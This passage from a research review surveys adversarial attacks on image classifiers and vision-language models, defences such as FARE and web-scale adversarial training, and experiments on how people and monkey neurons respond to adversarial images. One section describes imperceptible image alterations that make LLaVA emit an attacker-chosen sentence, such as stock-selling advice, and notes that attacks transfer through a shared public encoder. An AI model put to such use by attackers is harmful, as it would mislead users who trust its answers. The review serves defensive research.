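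| Task | Unaltered | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 84.0 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 59.6 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| OK-VQA questions (% correct) | 34.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| VizWiz questions (% correct) | 17.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

At 4/255, the model's captions scored lower than correct COCO captions shuffled among the wrong pictures, which score about 3. Showing the model four example pictures with captions first made hardly any difference.

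The model's measured robustness depends heavily on how many steps the attack runs, and a quick test would have made it look fairly robust. On 100 COCO pictures at 1/255, it scored 73.9 after one step, 19.4 after 100 and 7.5 after 5,000.

Most of the weakness seems to lie in the image encoder. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues took pictures altered to fool OpenFlamingo and gave them to LLaVA, which has the same CLIP encoder but a different language model. LLaVA's COCO score fell from 115.5 to 25.5. If the encoder is the weak part, a larger language model shouldn't help much. Consistent with this, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that neither a larger language model nor higher image resolution made several open models more robust.

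Newer open models also fail. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tested four of them on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Each model described every picture before and after the attack, and a separate language model judged whether the two descriptions meant the same thing. The third column below shows how often an attack made the model describe a different picture that the attacker had chosen at random.

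| Model | Description changed (%) | Described the attacker's picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 9.2 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 41.2 |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 26.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 2.0 |

Phi-3.5-Vision gave a wrong description after 93% of attacks. It was robust only in that attackers could almost never make it give a description they had chosen, which is harder than causing an error. Zini and colleagues call it "highly robust" in that respect.

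The attacks in this table used a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, which is more than six times the budget at which CLIP scored zero. That is too large to show which model is more robust to small changes. The judge may also have counted some descriptions as changed when only the wording differed. All four are fairly small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems of 2026. However, a bigger language model may not protect against these attacks, because the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL has the same image encoder as the 3-billion-parameter version tested here.

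### Fine-tuning CLIP to withstand attacks

In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao and colleagues (2022) tried to make CLIP more robust by fine-tuning it on attacked pictures. Their method, TeCoA, keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder on ImageNet so that an attacked picture of a dog still matches "dog" better than any other category name. This raised accuracy under attack by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 datasets not used for fine-tuning.

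TeCoA trains the encoder only to match images to ImageNet's category names, so the encoder's outputs can change in ways that harm other tasks. Its training loss also depends only on the direction of the output vector, while models such as LLaVA also use the vector's length.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues therefore dropped the labels and used the original CLIP as the reference. In their method, FARE, *f*₀ is the original image encoder, which stays frozen, and *f* is a copy that they train to make this loss small:

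$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(z)-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

For each picture, an attack searches for the altered version whose output from the new encoder is farthest from the original encoder's output for the unaltered picture. Training then reduces that distance. If this works, the new encoder gives nearly the same outputs as the original, and users can put it into LLaVA without retraining anything else. The researchers prove that if the output for a picture moves by 5% of its length, for example, its similarity to any caption changes by at most 0.1.

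Both methods can use a smaller or larger budget in training. These are the accuracies in percent, with the training budget in brackets:

| Image encoder | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, unaltered | 13 other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 20.5 |
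| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 |

This is the cleanest comparison between data and training method, because all five encoders have the same size and start from the same web-trained network. CLIP, trained on 400 million varied pictures, had no measurable robustness to perturbations of this size. Fine-tuning it with a different objective on ImageNet, a far smaller and less varied set of pictures, made it considerably more robust. The fine-tuning used only two passes through ImageNet, and for FARE this took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

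Some of that robustness carried over to renditions and sketches, although FARE's stronger version was fine-tuned almost entirely on photographs. At 2/255, it scored 61.6% on attacked renditions and 41.6% on attacked sketches. It also kept most of CLIP's accuracy on the unaltered images, scoring 80.2% on renditions and 56.7% on sketches.

The same encoder lost more accuracy on other kinds of images. Its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 77.7% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. FARE keeps the new encoder close to the old one only on ImageNet images, which probably explains why the new encoder does so badly on satellite images.

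FARE's tiny lead over TeCoA in the last column is not meaningful either. One of the 13 datasets, PCAM, consists of tissue images in two categories. FARE scores about 50% on it with or without an attack, as a model would if it gave nearly every image the same answer. No attack can lower that score, but the encoder isn't recognising anything. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31%.

FARE's advantage is clearer inside LLaVA. At 4/255, the COCO caption score was 3.1 with the original encoder, 35.3 with TeCoA and 40.9 with FARE. On unaltered pictures, the scores were 115.5, 88.3 and 102.4. Even FARE, the gentler method, made LLaVA somewhat worse at judging whether a named object was in a picture. Its F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, dropped from 84.5 to 76.3.

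Researchers are now trying to combine the two approaches. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) train one encoder of each kind at the same time and average their parameters. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep FARE's loss but also train the encoder to match each attacked picture with a full caption instead of a category name. They argue that class labels contain too little meaning for tasks like answering questions.

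### Adversarial training on a billion images

Fine-tuning introduces attacks only after ordinary training is finished. Using them from the start is much more expensive, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues call it impractical for large vision-language models. For the image encoder alone, however, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, had already done it with over a billion images. (Neither team is the one that set the 2023 CIFAR-10 record.)

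Researchers adversarially trained a vision transformer with about 1 billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. Earlier adversarially trained networks had at most about 200 million parameters. A frozen text encoder turned each caption into a target for the image encoder, so the images didn't need to be labeled by hand.

To save computation, the researchers did most of the training on pictures shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, with one attack step each. A short second stage used full-sized pictures and three attack steps. In a trial on ImageNet with a smaller network, training on the shrunken pictures took a quarter of the computation and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

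The large network reached 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Two years earlier, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) had reported 47.6% for its best network.

Although the network was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, it also beat earlier ℓ∞-trained models by 14.2 points under the ℓ2 norm and 12.9 points under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixel values. The ℓ1 limit was 75, enough to turn 25 black pixels white, whereas an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 can't turn even one black pixel white.

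This record doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the network was also five times larger than earlier ones and the training procedure was new. DataComp-1B has about 1,000 times as many images as ImageNet's usual training set. If the whole gain over networks trained on ImageNet came from the extra images, each tenfold increase would have added a little under 4 points, which is a rough upper estimate. At that rate, eliminating the remaining 29% error rate would take between seven and eight more tenfold increases, or more than 10^16 images. On CIFAR-10, the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicted a smaller gain of about 2 points from ten times more images.

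### Web-scale adversarial training inside LLaVA

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) put several robust encoders into LLaVA and measured the quality of its captions. The scores below are CIDEr averages over COCO and Flickr30k. The last column gives scores under a stronger attack, which tries several correct captions as starting points and repeats the attack on images on which it has not yet succeeded.

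| Image encoder | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| CLIP fine-tuned with FARE, ViT-L | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet only, ViT-B | 54.3 | 36.6 | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| Adversarial training on web images, ViT-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| Adversarial training on web images, ViT-H (larger) | 100.0 | 86.8 | 69.6 | 44.2 |

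Three of the encoders have the same ViT-L design, so network size can't explain the differences between them. The one trained adversarially on web images scored more than three times as high under the stronger attack as the one fine-tuned with FARE, and it also did better on unaltered pictures. However, the two encoders' training used different amounts of computation. FARE used attacks for only two passes through ImageNet, while the web-trained encoder's training used them throughout. The comparison therefore shows the combined benefit of more data and more adversarial training, but not how much each contributed.

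Malik and colleagues conclude that learning from captions is the critical factor and that scale without captions is not enough. Their evidence for the second claim is thin, because the encoder in the table that was trained without captions is smaller than the others and saw about a thousandth as many images. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of scale from the effect of captions. A fair test would adversarially train two equal networks on the same billion web images, one with captions and one without.

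They also tested a version of the ViT-H encoder that had gone through further adversarial training on ImageNet. It scored 82.9 on unaltered pictures and 32.9 under the stronger attack, compared with 100.0 and 44.2 for the version without this further training. Fine-tuning on ImageNet made this adversarially trained encoder less useful outside ImageNet, much as it had made ordinary CLIP models less robust to natural shifts.

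Adversarial training doesn't help if it leaves the weak part of the model unchanged. Training LLaVA's language side on attacked pictures while keeping the ordinary CLIP encoder lowered its caption score on unaltered pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and under the stronger attack the score fell to zero. With the web-trained ViT-L encoder, the same training raised the score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 but lowered the score on unaltered pictures by 4 points.

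### Whether tiny changes are a realistic test

Few people who want to fool a vision system have to keep their changes below 4/255. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter needs people to recognise the picture but doesn't mind if they notice it has been altered. For this reason, Zimmerli and colleagues set no limit on the size of a change and used visible alterations that keep a picture's meaning. Many ordinary failures, such as those caused by fog or an unusual viewpoint, involve no attacker but also involve much larger changes.

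Schlarmann and Hein reply that secrecy matters in some cases, such as when an attacker posts an altered picture online and an honest user asks a model about it. The user is likely to trust the answer if the picture looks normal and the model is usually right. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues made LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder give a sentence of the attacker's choosing, such as advice to sell stocks, in all 150 trials at 2/255. LLaVA with FARE's stronger version never did so, even at 4/255.

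These attacks require full access to the model, which real attackers often lack. But the images that fooled both OpenFlamingo and LLaVA show that access to a shared encoder can be enough, and CLIP's encoder is public.

A better reason to use small changes is that they check for errors close to ordinary inputs, which matter however attackers behave. If a person can't tell two pictures apart, a model that recognises objects as people do should give them the same label. CLIP's score of 0.0% on ImageNet means that for almost every picture it classifies correctly, some change of at most two steps per colour value makes it give a wrong label. That counts against the claim that CLIP has learned human-like categories.

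CLIP may still make such errors only rarely by accident. Malik and colleagues added random noise to attacked pictures before LLaVA processed them, which raised its performance from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The noise made little difference on unaltered pictures. It seems to push an attacked picture back out of a small region of error. An attacker who planned for the noise was still much less successful, though the researchers don't claim that it would stop one with complete knowledge of the defence. Their finding fits the earlier geometric argument that nearby errors can take up very little space. A low score on these tests is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will fail in bad weather.

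## How people respond to worst-case images

An attack with a budget of 2/255 lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.0%. Nobody has been able to measure a person's accuracy under an equally strong attack for comparison.

### Why nobody can attack a person directly

Attacks on networks follow the gradient of the loss, which a computer can get from one calculation if it has access to the network's internal numbers. Nobody has that access to a brain. An experimenter could instead change one value at a time and ask a person what the picture shows, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. At two seconds per trial, testing each value once would take about 84 hours for a single step of an attack on one picture. The method would also fail because changing a single value almost never alters a person's answer.

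Researchers alter pictures to fool a network, then test whether the pictures also fool people. The human error measured this way is a lower limit on worst-case error, because if people read the pictures correctly, human vision may be robust, or its weak points may differ from the network's. Most robust accuracies for networks, by contrast, come from attacks with full access to the network.

People probably have worst-case errors of some size. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the geometric argument of Ford and colleagues applies to any classifier that makes some mistakes on ordinary or noisy pictures, including a human.

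### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made the task hard enough for a small effect to show. The category pairs were cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They altered each picture so that ten ImageNet networks would choose the other category in its pair, and put a filter in front of each network to imitate the blurring of the human retina. The largest allowed change to any pixel was 32/255, which is 16 times the limit that defeated CLIP and large enough for people to notice.

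Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks, and pressed one of two buttons. Any added pattern makes a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also showed pictures with the alteration flipped upside down. Flipping keeps the amount of change the same but breaks its alignment with the object. The flipped alterations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the aligned ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

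People made more mistakes with the aligned alterations. Veerabadran and colleagues put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. Their data appears to be the same, since the design and the number of people per category pair match. If each person is counted once for each category pair they took, accuracy was lower with the aligned alteration than with the flipped one in 61 of 91 cases.

The alterations also pushed people towards a particular wrong answer. Elsayed and colleagues showed people images such as an airplane altered so that networks would classify it as a dog, and allowed only "cat" or "dog" as answers. People chose the intended category more than half the time, but the effect was significant only when they answered quickly.

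The researchers judged that people with unlimited time would generally not be fooled. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran a test with pictures of cats and dogs and no time limit, and the results mostly support this. Fifty people misclassified 13.5% of the pictures with the aligned alterations and 8.9% of the control pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference may arise because such large alterations cover up useful parts of the picture.

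### A bias is not a changed identification

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes, with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, and gave participants no time limit. In each of three main experiments, about 390 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given category. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people were asked which looked more like a cat.

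Averaged over the four budgets, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 54% of the time in one experiment and about 56% in the other two, where guessing would give 50%. The effect was statistically reliable even at a budget of 2/255. At that budget, in the experiment with two different target categories, people followed the alteration on 52% of trials, while a network that was not used to make the pictures followed it on 85.3%. Someone who followed the alteration on 4 trials in 100 and guessed on the rest would score 52%, and the equivalent figure for the network is about 71 trials in 100.

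This comparison is fairer than the one between people and CLIP's 0.0%, because the attack had no direct access to either the people or the network. The comparison still favours people somewhat, since an attack designed on networks will probably transfer better to another network than to a brain.

The experiment also measured a weaker effect than misclassification, since someone can find one omelette very slightly more cat-like than another and still have no doubt that both are omelettes. When people had to classify single altered pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. So there is good evidence that small worst-case changes influence human judgement, but not that they change what people think a picture shows.

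An earlier dispute concerned much the same distinction. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can anticipate the labels machines give such pictures. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people were making educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and the few answer choices. When Dujmović and colleagues controlled for these and other design details, agreement with the networks fell to near chance. The side-by-side experiments avoid some of these problems because the answer depends on a difference between two nearly identical pictures.

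Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people resist attacks better than networks do partly because people learn from richer data. They cite two studies in which larger training sets made networks more robust to attacks. They also list other differences, including the brain's feedback connections and its use of depth. Their experiments don't test any of these explanations.

### Changes that alter what people report seeing

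The attacks described so far came mainly from ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks and got a very different result. They altered photographs with several versions of ResNet-50, then showed people the altered images for 200 milliseconds without a mask. People chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

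When people saw pictures made with one of the adversarially trained networks at an ℓ2 budget of 30, they gave an answer other than the original category about 90% of the time. Pictures made with an ordinary network and the same budget had almost no effect. When the researchers chose the new answer in advance, people gave it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The effect changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

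How small a change of 30 is depends on the comparison. These are ℓ2 sizes for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with each value scaled from 0 to 1:

| Change | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 |
| Every value by 2/255, the budget that defeated CLIP | 3.0 |
| Every value by 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget | 12.2 |
| The change that altered about 90% of people's answers | 30 |
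| Every value by 32/255, the budget of Elsayed and colleagues | 48.7 |
| Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs | 130 |

The change that altered people's answers was about ten times as large as one that makes an ordinary web-trained model fail on nearly every picture. It was also smaller than the change Elsayed and colleagues used, which caused only a few extra errors. The tasks differed, but attacks made with the ordinary ResNet-50 failed in the same task with the same limit on the size of the change, so the choice of network clearly matters. This is good evidence that a failed attack on people reveals little about their worst case, since people looked almost immune to changes of this size before anyone tried adversarially trained networks.

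It is less clear that people were making a mistake. A budget of 30 is enough to turn 300 pixels from black to white, an area of about 17 by 17 pixels. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that anyone with a budget above 20 can fool people by pasting in a small picture of the target object, without using a model. Gaziv and colleagues found that blending in photographs of the target category within the same budget had no effect, so the size of the budget alone does not explain why their network's changes worked. But if a dog has been redrawn well enough that people see a bird, "bird" may be the right answer, just as "dog" may have been for the attacked CIFAR-10 horse. Longer viewing made little difference, which also suggests that the picture now contains evidence for a bird rather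 than a trick that works only at a glance.

People were still more robust than the network used in the attack. To make the comparison fairer, Gaziv and colleagues tested a second network with the same design and training, which the attack had no access to. Images had to be changed about twice as much to alter people's answers as often as this network's. The true difference may be smaller, because the second network resembled the attacked one much more closely than a human brain does.

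### Neurons in monkey visual cortex

Guo and colleagues came closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects. They fitted an adversarially trained network to the responses and used it to design altered pictures for each site. They then showed the monkey these pictures and refitted the network to the new responses, repeating this process over six days.

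For site *i* and picture *x*, they measured the largest change in the response *r*ᵢ that they could cause within an ℓ2 budget ε, averaged it over pictures, and divided it by the site's normal variation σᵢ:

$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)|\Big]$$

Dividing by normal variation allows a neural site, whose response is measured in spikes per second, to be compared with a unit in an artificial network. By this measure, the monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50 but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect model, so the sites' true sensitivity could be higher. At the smallest budget, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days as the model improved.

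A change of size 1 to a picture affected the neurons, but people who compared the altered and original pictures could tell whether they were identical only 51% of the time (chance was 50%). An average change of about 4 made a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred.

The monkey might still have identified the pictures correctly. The researchers designed each alteration for one site, while recognition depends on many neurons together, and an alteration that disrupts one site's response may leave most other neurons unaffected. Guo and colleagues suggest that later processing may correct such errors, or that primate recognition is less robust than it seems. Their data don't show which explanation is right, and they come from only 21 sites.

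### Robust networks and human categories

The results of Gaziv and colleagues show that adversarially trained networks have learned some of the features that people use, but not that their category boundaries match people's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the boundaries match, using pictures on which robust networks disagree.

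In one study, researchers took four ImageNet classifiers with robust accuracies of 42% to 62% against perturbations of size 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, they searched the output of an image generator for pictures that one classifier confidently labelled as, for example, a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit. Each of the 1,008 pictures received ten judgements.

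On pictures made so that two classifiers would disagree, each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50% because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with each person. The design did not force the four to score alike, but none did clearly better than the others. People agreed on what the pictures showed, and the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

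The better test used 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The models' agreement with people was therefore a little over halfway between chance and the level of agreement among people. These pictures were chosen to be difficult for robust classifiers, so agreement on ordinary photographs would be higher. Still, the result is strong evidence that making a model resistant to small changes doesn't give it human-like categories.

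People also differ from each other near category boundaries. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses pictures between two categories, such as bird and monkey, to study this variation and to steer individual people's choices. Fine-tuning a model on a group's answers improved its predictions on these pictures by about 4 points, and fine-tuning on an individual's answers improved them by about 2. If some weak points vary from person to person, an attack designed for the average person will miss some of them, which is another reason to treat the measured error as a lower limit.

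### Whether human-like models resist attacks better

If human vision is more robust than ordinary networks, making networks more human-like might protect them from worst-case images. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) examined whether more human-like models were more robust, using 144 models and 105 tests from Brain-Score, a collection that compares models with biological vision. Neural tests compare a model's internal activity with recordings from visual cortex, behavioural tests compare its answers with people's, and engineering tests measure accuracy, including on distorted pictures.

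They attacked the models with AutoAttack at budgets of 1/255 or less, because larger budgets would have reduced too many scores to zero. The table gives R², the share of the variance in robust accuracy that each average score accounts for.

| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 0.094 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| Behavioural | 0.057 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Engineering | 0.194 | 0.074 | 0.023 |

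At 1/255, none of the three relationships was statistically significant. Average similarity to human behaviour accounted for essentially none of the variation, although that average includes the error-consistency scores from the 2021 study of distorted images.

Some individual tests correlated more strongly with robustness. Models that resisted the strongest attack tended to rely more on shape in cue-conflict pictures and to respond to textures more as an early area of visual cortex does. These correlations don't establish Hoak and colleagues' conclusion that making models more human-like in these respects would make them more robust. Their sample includes adversarially trained models, and adversarial training is known to raise shape bias, so it could have produced both the robustness and the shape bias without either causing the other. They also calculated 315 correlations, of which about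 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if none were real.

Seven models with a first stage designed to imitate early visual cortex had seemed unusually robust in previous work. Hoak and colleagues excluded them because their design interferes with the gradients that attacks rely on, and suspect that the earlier results overestimated their robustness.

### Where successful attacks change the picture

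In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether successful attacks change the parts of a picture that people use. They measured two things for 283 models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. *Perturbation tolerance* is the average ℓ2 size of the smallest successful change they found. *Adversarial alignment* is the correlation between where the attack changed the picture and a map of the features that people find important, such as an animal's face.

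Fooling more accurate models required larger changes to the image (a rank correlation of 0.70 between ImageNet accuracy and tolerance), but those changes overlapped less with the features people use (a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and alignment). MixNet-L, which is 79.0% accurate, had an alignment of 0.38. A large EVA transformer with 89.6% accuracy had an alignment of −0.15, so attacks on it tended to concentrate where people don't look for evidence.

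The gain in tolerance is compatible with CLIP's score of zero, because a score of zero can hide small gains. However, the attack used only three steps at each perturbation size. OpenFlamingo looked fairly robust until researchers ran many more steps, and the same could be true of some of these models. Linsley and colleagues found a similar pattern with a stronger attack, but only in a very small test.

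They attribute the gain partly to larger networks and training sets. But their main analysis compares models by accuracy, so it can't separate the effect of data from that of network size or design. If more data did contribute, it made the models harder to fool without making their remaining errors more human-like.

Training on human feature maps changed this pattern. Linsley and colleagues trained 14 networks with an extra penalty when the pixels that most affected a network's answer differed from those that people had marked as important. The maps covered nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a tolerance of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but it was 14 points more accurate on ordinary pictures. Attacks on these networks mostly changed features such as a monkey's face and changed the background little.

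The improvement in alignment is nearly guaranteed by the training, because the attack follows the same gradients that the extra penalty trained to match the human maps. The improvement in tolerance is more informative, since the training did not directly optimize for it. Linsley and colleagues expect attacks on such networks to affect people in the same way and so become easier to notice, but they did not show the altered pictures to anyone, and a change to a monkey's face can still look like meaningless noise.
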